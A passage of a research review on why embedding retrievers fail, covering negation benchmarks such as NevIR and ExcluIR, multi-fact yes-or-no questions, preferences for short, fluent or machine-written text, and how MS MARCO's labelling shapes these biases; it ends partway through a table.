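### A statement and its denial

The NevIR benchmark tests negation with pairs of passages that are nearly identical except that one negates a key point. Each pair has two queries, and each query matches a different passage. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right passage higher for both queries, so random ranking scores 25%. A model that ignores the negation ranks the same passage higher both times and scores zero. A score below 25% therefore indicates that the model ranks the same passage higher for both queries more often than chance.

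van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, found that most embedding models scored below 25%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 22.6%, and the best single-vector model, GritLM-7B, reached 39.0%. ColBERTv2 scored only 12.8%, so keeping a vector for every token did not solve the problem. Models that read the query and passages together did better: a Jina reranker scored 65.2%, GPT-4o 70.1% and the reasoning model o3-mini 77.3%. People score 100%.

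Newer embedding models still give a document and its contradiction almost the same score. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse one claim in a document and leave the rest unchanged, which produced 63,372 pairs. They scored both versions against the original search topic. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58.1% of pairs and jina-embeddings-v5-text-small in 56.3%. The typical difference in score was 0.01 or less. BM25 scored the original higher in 83.9% of pairs.

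The researchers conclude that BM25 distinguishes the two versions better. Its scores do separate them better, but BM25 does not represent denial, so the difference can only come from changes in query words or document length. A query that only names a topic also doesn't indicate which side should rank higher. Some edits may also have failed, since one human annotator judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of a sample, and a second judged this in 58%.

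Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, offer an explanation based on the training objective. A contrastive loss pushes texts with different content apart, but opposite statements share nearly all their content. In-batch negatives do little to correct this, because a randomly chosen document almost never contradicts the relevant one. Petcu and colleagues also point out that negation can be part of a word's meaning, as in "lack" or "refuse", so a model that learned to handle "not" could still miss the negation in such words.

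Training on NevIR's own examples improves NevIR scores but worsens retrieval on MS MARCO. It raised one single-vector model's NevIR score from 11.1% to 50.1%, but left its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO (the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct result) at only 0.06. When van den Elsen and colleagues used performance on both datasets to choose when to stop training, the model scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO.

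It is unclear how much a perfect NevIR score would help with ordinary yes-or-no questions. Clark and colleagues report that BoolQ's questions and passages rarely contain negation. A "no" answer usually follows from a positive statement that rules the proposition out, like the one about the taipan.

This also limits systems that look for negation words. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for medical abstracts contradicting a given claim. It retrieves 1,000 abstracts, keeps only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of", and has a small language model pick out the contradictions. The filter would discard the sentence about the taipan. On 64 contradicted claims from the SciFact dataset, the system reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.766 with a dense retriever and 0.750 with BM25, while a simpler BM25 version without the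 filter scored 0.109.

Another version scored 0.023. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this failure to embeddings that cannot represent negation, though they also suspect the version's elaborate scoring formula. The formula is the more likely cause. The dense retriever with the filter scored 0.766, so its embeddings must have brought many of the contradicting abstracts into the pool.

Finding contradictions in a full-sized collection is much harder. In a 2025 TREC task that used about 30 million PubMed abstracts, human assessors examined eight systems. Under the strict standard, the highest-scoring system was correct for 8.3% of the abstracts it offered as contradictions, and three systems found none. Such abstracts may be rare, so the low scores are not necessarily due to the retrievers alone.

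### Exclusions inside the query

*BoolQuestions* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether retrievers follow the logical operators AND, OR and NOT in a query. Despite its name, it does not test yes-or-no answers. GPT-4 wrote the queries from groups of related passages. One query is for causes of upper abdominal pain other than liver problems, so a passage about heartburn is correct and one about an enlarged liver is wrong.

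The strongest retriever in the test, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, did worst on NOT queries. On web passages, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.52 for AND, 0.56 for OR and 0.17 for NOT. On Wikipedia, the figures were 0.76, 0.83 and 0.52. Its top ten results also included 41% of the excluded passages from the web and 89% of those from Wikipedia. Incomplete labels probably explain part of the low NOT scores. Many passages could explain abdominal pain without mentioning the liver, for example, but each query has only one or two passages labeled as correct.

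The researchers tried two remedies on an older model that returned 54.6% of the excluded web passages in its top ten results. Splitting each query into simple ones and subtracting the unwanted results reduced that share to 3.9%, but the mean reciprocal rank on NOT queries fell from 0.130 to 0.109. Further training on NOT queries reduced the share to 38.7% and raised the mean reciprocal rank to 0.137. *Boolean-aware Attention for Dense Retrieval* (2025) instead adds a component for logical operators to BERT, which improved retrieval over standard BERT models.

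*ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested only queries that exclude something, such as a request for science-fiction films of 2019 other than *Avengers: Endgame*. BM25 ranked the wanted document above the excluded one for 53.5% of queries, DPR for 58.8% and GTR, the best model, for 68.3%. Random ranking would do so half the time.

Learning one kind of negation does not necessarily help with the other. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained models on either NevIR or ExcluIR and tested them on both. A single-vector model, ColBERT and a language-model reranker did not improve on the dataset they had not been trained on. Only MonoT5, a reranker that scores one passage at a time, improved on both.

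### Questions that need several facts

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that do not spell out the reasoning they require. To answer the question in the title, a system must find when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then compare the dates. Answering "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" requires facts about where penguins live and about Miami.

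Similarity to the whole question doesn't reliably identify the facts needed to answer it. If the vectors for "Aristotle" and "laptop" are at right angles, a paragraph that covers one of them plus its dates has a cosine of 0.5 with the question. A joke about Aristotle's laptop that contains only those two ideas has a cosine of 1. Geva and colleagues further reduced the overlap by giving question writers a single term, such as "silk", instead of a paragraph they might copy from.

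According to *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering* (2022), the original StrategyQA baseline had a recall at 10 of 0.221, so its top 10 results contained less than a quarter of the annotated evidence. Splitting the question into steps, retrieving for each and reranking the results raised recall to 0.457. Both figures predate current embedding models. They may also understate success, because a system could reach the right answer through paragraphs the annotators did not choose.

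Splitting the question reduces the number of facts per search, but it also removes the yes-or-no form. For example, "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" becomes questions such as "When was the laptop invented?" We therefore can't tell from the improvement how much of the difficulty came from the yes-or-no form.

### Should the retriever decide?

One response to these failures is that a retriever only needs to find the relevant passages, and a reranker or language model can then determine whether the answer is yes or no. This is even desirable for disputed questions, because a retriever that returns only one side is little help to a reader who wants both.

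The approach works fairly well for negation. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed NevIR's test passages in a collection of 2,081 passages and searched it with a combination of dense retrieval, learned word weights and BM25. Both passages in the query's pair were in the top ten for 93% of the 2,736 queries evaluated. A second model then reranked the top 20.

| Ranking | Right passage above its counterpart | Right for both queries of a pair | Right passage in first place |
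|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 52.3% | 10.8% | 33.6% |
| Reranked by BGE | 69.8% | 43.4% | 57.0% |
| Reranked by Qwen3-14B | 77.4% | 59.0% | 59.2% |

The first stage found both passages but barely distinguished them, and the rerankers corrected many of its errors. The reranker Qwen3-14B graded each passage separately from 0 to 4. When the grades differed, the correct passage got the higher one 91.9% of the time. For 27% of queries, both passages got the same grade, usually a 4, and stayed in the first stage's order. Asking the model to compare the two passages directly might help, but Bian and colleagues did not test this.

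They also show that a ranker can score better on pairs and still make search worse. A ranker they trained only on the paired passages put the right passage above its counterpart 56.6% of the time, more often than the first stage did. But it dropped the right passage from an average rank of 4 to 92, where it would rarely reach a user or language model.

Leaving the judgment to a second model works less well when the retriever misses the passage needed to make it. In BERDS, at least a third of the top five passages contained none of the listed positions, and the StrategyQA baseline missed more than three quarters of the evidence. Reranking a longer list might recover some of the missing passages, but the web contains far more competing passages than a collection of 2,081.

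### How little of the evidence concerns polar questions

Most of these benchmarks test a difficulty that polar questions can have, rather than polar questions themselves.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Are the queries polar? | Does it test retrieval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Inferring an answer from one passage | All | No, it supplies the passage |
| BERDS, Kialo part | Finding passages that take each side | 91% | Yes |
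| NevIR | Distinguishing a passage from its negation | Not necessarily | Usually only between two passages |
| *Coverage Under Contradiction* | Finding evidence for original and reversed claims | No, they are topics | Yes |
| ExcluIR | Following an exclusion in the query | No | Yes |
| BoolQuestions | Following AND, OR and NOT in the query | Some | Yes |
| StrategyQA | Finding and combining several facts | All | Yes |

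BERDS and StrategyQA come closest to testing whether yes-or-no questions make retrieval harder, but neither compares them with other questions about the same facts. *StratRAG* (2026) does report retrieval scores by question type. A retriever that combined word matching with embeddings had a recall at 2 of 0.83 on yes-or-no questions and 0.67 on bridge questions, which link two documents through something the question may not name. The test contains only 12 yes-or-no questions, so this is weak evidence that they are relatively easy. Sturua and colleagues also scored jina-embeddings-v3 on yes-or-no questions as a separate group.

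A direct test would ask about the same fact in both forms, such as "When was Obama born?" and "Was Obama born in 1962?", and search the same collection each time. The yes-or-no questions would need to include both correct and incorrect details. An incorrect detail is missing from the right passage but may appear in a wrong one, so a retriever that relies on similarity should do worse on questions that contain one.

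## Do retrievers prefer low-quality documents?

The fourth failure in the jina-embeddings-v3 report is a preference for short, repetitive or uninformative texts, including pages that are on topic but useless because they repeat a yes-or-no question without answering it.

Relevance depends on both the document and the query, while quality depends mostly on the document. An excellent guide to bicycle repair is irrelevant to a query about descaling a kettle. Quality also has several parts, and a document can have one without the others.

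| Kind of quality | Meaning | A text about kettles that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | The reader learns something useful | "Kettle descaling tips: how to descale your kettle" |
| Accuracy | The statements are true | A clear guide that recommends olive oil |
| Fluency | The text is grammatical and easy to read | "Vinegar in kettle put, one hour is wait, after rinse" |
| Trustworthiness | The source gives a reason to believe the text | A correct guide from an account that also posts scams |

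Sturua and colleagues define document quality only by informativeness. This overlaps with relevance, because a text without an answer is a poor result whether it is called low-quality or irrelevant.

A retriever can return poor texts without preferring them. Suppose a collection has 20 useful pages about descaling kettles and five useless ones. A retriever that ignores quality would put a useless page first about 20% of the time. If a retriever did so 60% of the time, something that accompanies poor quality, most likely similarity to the query, must be raising the score.

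### "Pass" as an argument

The best-documented case comes from Touché 2020, a collection of 382,545 arguments from debate websites with 49 test queries, such as "Should bottled water be banned?" Each argument has a title that states a conclusion and a body that should support it. Neural retrievers had repeatedly performed worse than BM25 on this collection. Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*.

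For the query "Should social security be privatized?", the top result from the dense retriever DRAGON+ had a title supporting privatization and a body containing only the word "Pass". Contriever's top result had the same title, and its body was only a thank-you to an opponent for the debate. BM25 returned an argument that cited a World Bank report.

The table shows how many of each system's top ten results were both non-relevant and shorter than 20 words, followed by nDCG@10 at three stages of the study. CITADEL+ keeps several vectors per document, and SPLADEv2 gives learned weights to words.

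| Retriever | Short, non-relevant results | Original data | After filtering | After new judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.8% | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 4.5% | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 14.6% | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 26.5% | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 35.9% | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 51.6% | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

About a fifth of the arguments in the collection are this short. TAS-B's 51.6% is far above that share, so it favored them rather than just ignoring quality, while CITADEL+ and SPLADEv2 were below a fifth. The comparison is rough because short texts may be more common on these 49 topics than elsewhere in the collection.

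For the filtering stage, Thakur and colleagues deleted every title and removed the arguments with bodies under 20 words. All six scores rose, but BM25 gained 0.100, more than any neural model except TAS-B. Deleting the titles helped BM25 in particular, so the effect of removing short texts can't be separated out from these gains. Still, the gains suggest that short texts explain much of TAS-B's deficit and less of the other neural models'.

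Missing labels mattered more. Even after filtering, more than half of each system's top ten results had never been judged by human assessors, and the standard scoring treats unjudged results as wrong. The researchers hired annotators with debating experience to grade 1,064 of these results, and about 78% turned out to be relevant. With the new labels, TAS-B's score more than doubled. BM25 still came first, but its lead over TAS-B was now 0.103, half the original 0.205. The annotators agreed only modestly (a Fleiss κ of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which might be expected when people grade arguments.

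The new labels do not show that the short texts themselves were good results. The filter removed 429 documents that the original assessors had judged, and they had given 382 of those the lowest grade.

Another experiment suggests why the short texts ranked so high. The researchers appended ten machine-generated questions to every argument. A text whose whole body was "They are bad", under a title about banning cigarettes, gained questions such as "are spiders bad". These nonsensical additions improved TAS-B's rankings, presumably because they diluted the match between short texts and the query. A title that restates the query matches it closely, like the sentence that only raises a question about sea snakes, and a body such as "Pass" adds almost nothing to move the text's vector away from the query.

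Thakur and colleagues also joined documents to copies of themselves. According to one retrieval axiom, this should not lower a document's score. BM25 satisfied the axiom in 99.6% of cases and TAS-B in only 35.2%. The researchers consider TAS-B's result a defect, but in terms of quality it is arguably a merit, since a text that says everything twice is no better than the original. The result also means that the preference for short documents, which Fayyaz and colleagues found to be stronger than the preference for repeated names, need not come with a general preference for repetitive text.

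### A preference that needs no query

The short texts on Touché benefit from resembling the query. A retriever might also favour certain documents whatever the query. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* calls this a relevance prior, which is the probability, estimated from the document alone, that annotators would mark it as relevant.

To measure it, the researchers took the finished document vectors φ(*d*) of the embedding model bge-en-icl and trained a simple classifier on them:

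$$\hat P(R\mid d)=\sigma\big(w\cdot\phi(d)+b\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The positive examples were about 2.3 million documents marked as relevant in the model's own training data, and the negatives were about 13 million hard negatives. The classifier never receives a query. If relevant documents had nothing in common beyond matching their queries, it would do no better than chance on new documents.

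The prior often did much better than guessing. Its AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant document gets a higher prior than a randomly chosen unjudged one. This was about 0.93 on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, 0.84 on the Wikipedia paragraphs of MIRACL and 0.76 on NQ. It was only 0.62 on MS MARCO and 0.50, which is chance, on the scientific claims of SciFact. Priors computed from three different embedding models correlated at 0.49 to 0.69. Part of the signal exists before retrieval training, but on eight of ten datasets bge-en-icl separated relevant from unjudged documents better than its underlying language model did.

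To test whether priors affect rankings, the researchers computed each relevant document's findability, which is the average of one divided by its rank over all queries it is relevant to, counting zero for any query where it ranked worse than 100th. A document that ranks first, fourth and 150th for its three queries has a findability of (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.42. On most datasets, documents with higher priors had higher findability for all three neural models. BM25 showed no consistent pattern.

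High-prior documents might be longer or contain more names, so the researchers paired 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs from the top tenth of the prior with similar ones from the bottom tenth, matching them on ten features that included length, names, rare words and position in the article. A language model wrote four queries for each paragraph. The neural models still found the high-prior paragraphs more easily, and BM25's gap was much smaller. The researchers did not match the paragraphs on fame, and one pair consists of the National Railway Museum in York and a row of historic shops in New Providence, Iowa. The gap could therefore partly reflect how much the underlying language model has learned about each subject.

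A smaller experiment shows that training can create such a preference. The researchers added a meaningless marker to 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others, then trained two small retrievers. On test data where the marker was unrelated to relevance, the retrievers had more trouble finding relevant documents without it. This gap did not appear when half of each group had carried the marker in training.

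### Does the prior follow quality?

To find out which documents benefit, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare 500 pairs of high-prior and low-prior documents from each of four collections and describe the difference. A second language model then used the description to sort 250 new documents. The last column shows how often it sorted them correctly, where chance is 50%.

| Collection | High prior | Low prior | Sorted correctly |
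|---|---|---|---|
| MIRACL (Wikipedia) | Full explanations | Fragments and isolated facts | 78% |
| LoTTE (forum answers) | Theory and concepts | Step-by-step instructions | 74% |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | Clean educational text | Badly formatted or commercial text | 69% |
| SCIDOCS (abstracts) | Health and behaviour | Computing and mathematics | 59% |

On MS MARCO, the prior follows quality fairly well. The low-prior passages contain garbled apostrophes, words with missing letters and advertising copy. The prior does not follow quality on LoTTE, where one low-prior answer gives the exact command someone needs to discard a program's output. On SCIDOCS, high-prior and low-prior documents differ mainly in subject. The prior seems to be higher for text that resembles an encyclopedia entry, and such text is also of higher quality when the alternative is a broken web page.

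Longer documents also tended to have higher priors on ten of eleven datasets, with correlations of up to 0.45. This seems to conflict with the Touché results, in which short texts ranked higher. Both results can be true if a text such as "Pass" scores slightly lower because it is a fragment but much higher because its title matches the query. Nobody has measured the prior of the Touché texts, so this explanation is untested. The models also differ, since the Touché study used retrievers from 2021 to 2023, mostly built on BERT-sized networks, whereas bge-en-icl and the two others are large language models adapted for retrieval.

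### Fluent text and true answers

Earlier evidence suggested that rankers are somewhat sensitive to quality. In *ABNIRML*, MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020) collected pairs of texts that differ mainly in one property and recorded which text each ranker scored higher. A pair counts as +1 if the ranker clearly prefers the first text, −1 if it clearly prefers the second, and 0 if the difference is too small to matter in a typical top ten. The result is the average over all pairs, so a ranker that clearly prefers the first text in 40% of pairs and the second in 16% scores +0.24.

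| First text compared with second | BM25 | ANCE (dense) | ColBERT | BERT reranker | T5 reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence corrected by a fluent speaker / original | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Original passage / copy with misspellings | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.42 | +0.09 | +0.27 |
| Passage plus an irrelevant sentence / original | −0.03 | +0.39 | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.27 |
| True country or city / false one | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.09 | +0.30 |
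| True person / false one | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.14 |

The neural rankers tended to rank fluent sentences higher, though the effect was not strong. BM25 does not model grammar, and it ranks misspelled text lower because the misspelled words no longer match the query.

The third row shows a failure, because adding an irrelevant sentence to the end of a passage raised its score in every neural model shown, even though it made the passage less informative per word. MaxSim partly explains this for ColBERT, since extra tokens add chances to match and carry no penalty. The rise in ANCE's scores is harder to explain, given the evidence that unrelated text dilutes a single vector.

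Some preferences depended on the random starting point of training. MacAvaney and colleagues trained the BERT reranker five times from different starting points and tested each version on CNN articles and their summaries. One version favoured the summaries (+0.15), while another favoured the full articles (−0.42). A preference for short or long text found in one model may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

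To test whether models favour accurate text, MacAvaney and colleagues took passages from NQ and replaced the correct answer with another of the same type, such as one city with another. ColBERT and the T5 rerankers tended to score the correct version higher, and the researchers infer that these models use knowledge about the world. But Word Mover's Distance, which only compares fixed vectors for individual words, scored between +0.16 and +0.34 on the same tests, about as high as T5. It succeeds because the right answer tends to be a word associated with the words in the question, not because it can check facts.

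Avigad and colleagues ran a test with almost the same design, in which "India" competed with "Bulgaria" as the object. Retrievers preferred the expected answer, which is usually the true one when the fact is well known, so the result favours the same reading. If that reading is right, the preference for accuracy in *ABNIRML* is largely a preference for familiarity, and it should disappear where the truth is obscure or has changed.

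### How well can newer models tell true from false?

Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) ran a harder test of this in *Fact or Facsimile?*, comparing 12 retrievers and rerankers with the language models they were built from. Each question consists of the start of a passage and four possible next sentences. One is true, and each of the others contains a small error. After a description of the Telegraph Act, for example, the true sentence gives "Telegraph Bill" as a possible name for the bill, and a false one gives "Wireless Bill".

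The original language models picked the sentence they scored as most predictable and were typically right 60% to 70% of the time. The retrievers picked the sentence with the highest cosine similarity to the opening and were typically right 25% to 35% of the time, when chance alone would give 25%. Rerankers also did worse than their base models.

The best retriever, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, picked the true sentence from four candidates 33.3% of the time. When Wu and colleagues added 996 sentences from other questions, its accuracy dropped only to 26.6%, compared with 0.1% for random choice. Although they present this as a sign of weakness, it shows that the retriever is good at finding sentences on the right subject. It is poor at identifying which of those sentences is true.

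GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the true sentences so that they resembled the query as little as possible. On questions that one retriever and one reranker had previously answered correctly, accuracy fell to around 30%. The test was severe because the false sentences kept their original wording, which gave them an advantage in similarity, but it also shows that wording can easily outweigh truth.

The comparison with base models is imperfect because language models learn to predict the next sentence, whereas retrievers learn to match queries with passages. The result does not prove that retrieval training erased any knowledge. The retrievers may still contain it in a form that cosine similarity does not use, although the effect is the same for someone searching.

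### Who wrote the text?

Trustworthiness is even harder to detect from an embedding, because the same paragraph gets the same embedding whether it appears on a government website or an anonymous forum. Systems that use the source must add that information separately. *MIRAGE* (2026), a design for protecting retrieval-augmented generation from misinformation, ranks passages by embedding similarity and later adds a hand-set trust value based on the web address. Wikipedia gets 0.90, government and university sites 0.80, commercial sites 0.50 and forums 0.20. The rule is crude, since a correct forum answer gets a lower value than an error on Wikipedia.

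*Integrity and Junkiness Failure Handling for Embedding-based Retrieval* (2023), which predates current embedding models, describes search on a social network. It distinguishes irrelevant "junk" from "integrity" failures, such as fake news and hate speech. Embedding-based retrieval produced roughly 70% of the failed results in searches for groups. A better measure of relevance could reduce the junk, but it wouldn't necessarily remove fake news, which can be relevant to the search.

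### The preference for machine-written text

Several studies have found that dense retrievers rank a language model's rewrite of a passage above the human original, even though the two mean the same thing. Researchers call this source bias. It favors smooth text over clumsy text, but the higher rank doesn't reflect better content, because the rewrite contains no new information.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, published in February 2026, tracks the preference across the stages of training. The researchers used SciFact and NQ320K, a version of NQ, and paired each with a copy rewritten by the language model Llama 2. They merged both copies into one collection and scored each ranking twice, first counting only the human version of the right passage as correct, then only the machine version. The table shows the difference between the two scores for the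 top result, as a percentage of their average. A positive number means the retriever preferred human text.

| Retriever and collection | Before supervised training | Trained on MS MARCO | Trained on the collection's human text | Trained on its machine rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
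| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before supervised training, the eight cases split evenly between favouring human text and favouring machine text. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight favoured machine text. The table supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text. In three cases the preference moved towards human text, because the model had started with an even stronger preference for machine text.

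MS MARCO training also damaged some of these models. On SciFact, AugTriever All's score fell from 24.7 to 3.0 on the human passages and from 22.7 to 6.3 on the machine versions. With 300 queries, the −71.4 figure comes from roughly 9 successes on human passages and 19 on machine versions. Contriever's results are cleaner evidence because they come from the publicly available MS MARCO version, which still retrieves well. Its preference reversed on both collections.

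The preference for machine text is common among dense retrievers, but it also depends on the training text. All four models favoured human passages after training on NQ320K's human text, but after training on machine rewrites they favoured machine text in seven of eight cases. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found the preference for machine text in nearly every test of retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels, but mixed results for general-purpose embedding models.

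### Is predictable text the cause?

Machine-written text usually has low perplexity, which means that a language model finds it predictable. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i)\right)$$

where *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the token that actually occurs. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

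In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed that retrievers score predictable (low-perplexity) texts higher. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different sampling temperatures, which control how random its word choices are. Less random rewrites had lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher relevance scores on average. The correlation between average perplexity and average relevance score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

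To estimate the causal effect of perplexity on the retriever's score, the researchers used whether a human or a machine wrote each text as a stand-in for changes in perplexity that do not depend on meaning. The estimated effect was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset and statistically significant in ten of those. This method assumes that machine rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. If rewriting also changes sentence structure or word choice in ways that raise the score, the estimate wrongly includes that effect.

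The February 2026 study tested the explanation on individual pairs of human and machine versions of a passage. The researchers reattached BERT's word-predicting component to each retriever and measured how predictable each version was to that retriever. If low perplexity caused the preference, the more predictable version should usually score higher. It did so in close to 50% of pairs, the level expected by chance, and often in fewer. For Contriever on SciFact, the figure was 42.2% before MS MARCO training and 46.1% afterwards, when the model clearly favoured machine text.

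This is good evidence against perplexity as the main cause within pairs, but the perplexities may be noisy, because BERT's component was trained on BERT's own vectors and retrieval training changes them. Noise would push agreement towards 50%. Perplexity could still have a small effect across many documents.

### Which kinds of quality count?

The most consistent evidence is that retrievers prefer fluent text. Rankers from 2020 favoured corrected sentences, and the larger models used for the relevance priors favour clean web text over garbled text. However, this is a preference for a familiar style, and it extends to machine rewrites that add no information.

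Retrievers rank accurate documents higher when the true answer is also the expected one, but otherwise accuracy barely affects the ranking. A source's trustworthiness has no effect unless the document's wording shows signs of the source.

The jina-embeddings-v3 report concerns quality in the sense of informativeness, and whether retrievers favour the less informative text depends on what it competes with. An encyclopedic explanation has an advantage over a fragment, but a practical instruction can be penalised for looking like a fragment. The explanation can lose to a short text that restates the query, as often happened with TAS-B and Contriever on Touché. "Preference for low-quality documents" fairly describes some older dense retrievers' results on that collection, but it misleads about the cause, since there would be no reason for the same "Pass" to rank highly under an unrelated title.

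## Do the failures come from the training data or from the single vector?

On Touché, a document whose only text below the title was "Pass" ranked highly because its title matched the query. Training may have taught the retrievers to reward a matching title, or a single vector may be unable to represent that no argument follows the title. Either cause could explain all four failures, but the two lead to different predictions.

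| Change | Prediction if the data are the cause | Prediction if the single vector is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same architecture on data in which the cue no longer predicts relevance | The failure shrinks, even on new queries | The failure persists on new queries |
| Train a different architecture on the same data | The failure persists | The failure shrinks |

Using a single vector could cause failures in two ways. The vector may have too few numbers for every useful combination of documents to reach the top of a ranking. It may also lose a detail, such as the publisher of a video game, because the model computes the document's vector before receiving the question. Longer vectors would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

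### How MS MARCO's relevant passages came to share words with their queries

Many of the retrievers discussed so far were trained on MS MARCO. Microsoft built it by taking questions from Bing's search logs, using Bing to find documents for each one, extracting passages automatically and having human editors mark the useful ones (Martins, 2020, *Why you should NOT use MS MARCO to evaluate semantic search*). Gupta and MacAvaney (2022), in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, add that the editors usually saw only the top ten passages from a single system. If none of the ten contained an answer, the question was left out of the ranking data, which excluded 38% of the training questions and 45% of the development questions.

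A passage could therefore become a positive example only if Bing had already ranked it highly for that question. If Bing missed a passage because it answered in unexpected words, that passage could not be marked. According to *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023), even the collection itself contains only passages that Bing connected with one of about a million queries.

Bing does more than match words, so we cannot tell from this procedure alone how strong the bias is. Martins compared the BM25 scores of relevant documents with those of random ones and found that almost all the relevant documents scored high enough for a word search to find them. Embeddings could also find relevant documents, but they added almost nothing to word matching. Relevant documents would share more words with the query than random ones under any procedure, so this comparison makes the bias look larger than it is.

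*PolQA* (2022), a Polish question-answering dataset, gives better evidence because it includes candidate passages found in several ways. With words reduced to their dictionary forms, the passages marked as relevant contained 35.6% of a question's words when people searched by hand, 42.8% when a neural retriever proposed the candidates and 51.5% when a word-matching retriever did.

Such labels make shared words a useful cue, as in the example with *The Lord of the Rings*. Gupta and MacAvaney tested how narrower selection affects a model by training the reranker monoT5 only on passages that had ranked first in the editors' lists. The resulting model performed up to 9.9% worse than the published one on more completely labelled data. They did not measure how much either model relied on shared words, so the test shows that selection affects training but not that it creates this shortcut.

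The same bias can hide an improvement. *BEIR* (2021) found that assessors for the TREC-COVID collection had not judged 6.4% of BM25's top ten results and 31.8% of those from the dense retriever TAS-B. As on Touché, a retriever that stopped relying on shared words could therefore lose points for returning relevant documents that nobody had labelled.

### How relevance labels can reward a style

Labels can also reward properties unrelated to the query. Huang and colleagues argue that this is how retrievers learn to rank machine-written text above human text. They tested three encoders before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO, using 14 collections that pair human passages with machine-written versions. Their measure is the share of human text in the top five results minus the share of machine text, with higher ranks weighted more. It runs from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human).

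The encoders favoured machine text in 16 of the 42 combinations of encoder and collection before this training, and in 38 afterwards. Training shifted the preference towards machine text in only 34 of the 42, although Huang and colleagues describe the shift as consistent. In the other eight, the encoder already favoured machine text and training weakened the preference. Training on the labels seems to give different encoders a similar, fairly mild preference for machine text.

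Their theoretical argument starts from the contrastive loss. The best strategy for lowering it is to compare how often a document turns up as the relevant one for a query with how often it turns up as a negative. A model with unlimited data that could compute any function would end up with the score

$$s^*(q,d)=\ln P_{+}(d\mid q)-\ln P_{-}(d\mid q)+C_q$$

Here $P_{+}$ is the probability that the document turns up as the relevant one for the query, and $P_{-}$ is the probability that it turns up as a negative. The constant $C_q$ depends only on the query and does not affect the ranking. Now describe each document by its meaning *M* and its surface properties *A*, such as fluency. The rules of probability split the difference between the two logarithms into two parts:

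$$s^*(q,d)=\ln\frac{P_{+}(M\mid q)}{P_{-}(M\mid q)}+\ln\frac{P_{+}(A\mid q,M)}{P_{-}(A\mid q,M)}+C_q$$

The part with *M* alone rewards the right meaning. The part with *A* is zero if relevant and irrelevant documents of the same meaning are equally fluent. Otherwise, a model must take fluency into account to reach the lowest possible loss.

Suppose that 80% of the relevant passages are fluent but only 40% of the negatives with similar meaning are. A fluent passage gains ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69, and a clumsy one loses ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. The difference between them is 1.79, or a cosine difference of 0.09 at a temperature of 0.05. That is enough to reorder passages that match the query about equally well.

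The same reasoning applies to shared words or any other cue. A shortcut therefore need not be a sign of poor training, because a model that minimises the loss perfectly will use every cue that separates the two groups. With limited data and capacity, a real model may learn a cue more or less strongly than the formula implies.

Huang and colleagues tested the argument by changing only the negatives. In-batch negatives are passages that editors marked as relevant to other queries, so they should resemble the relevant passage in style. Hard negatives come from the wider collection, where passages tend to be less predictable to a language model. If the argument is right, training with hard negatives should produce a stronger preference for machine text.

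| Test collection | In-batch negatives only | In-batch plus one hard negative | One hard negative only |
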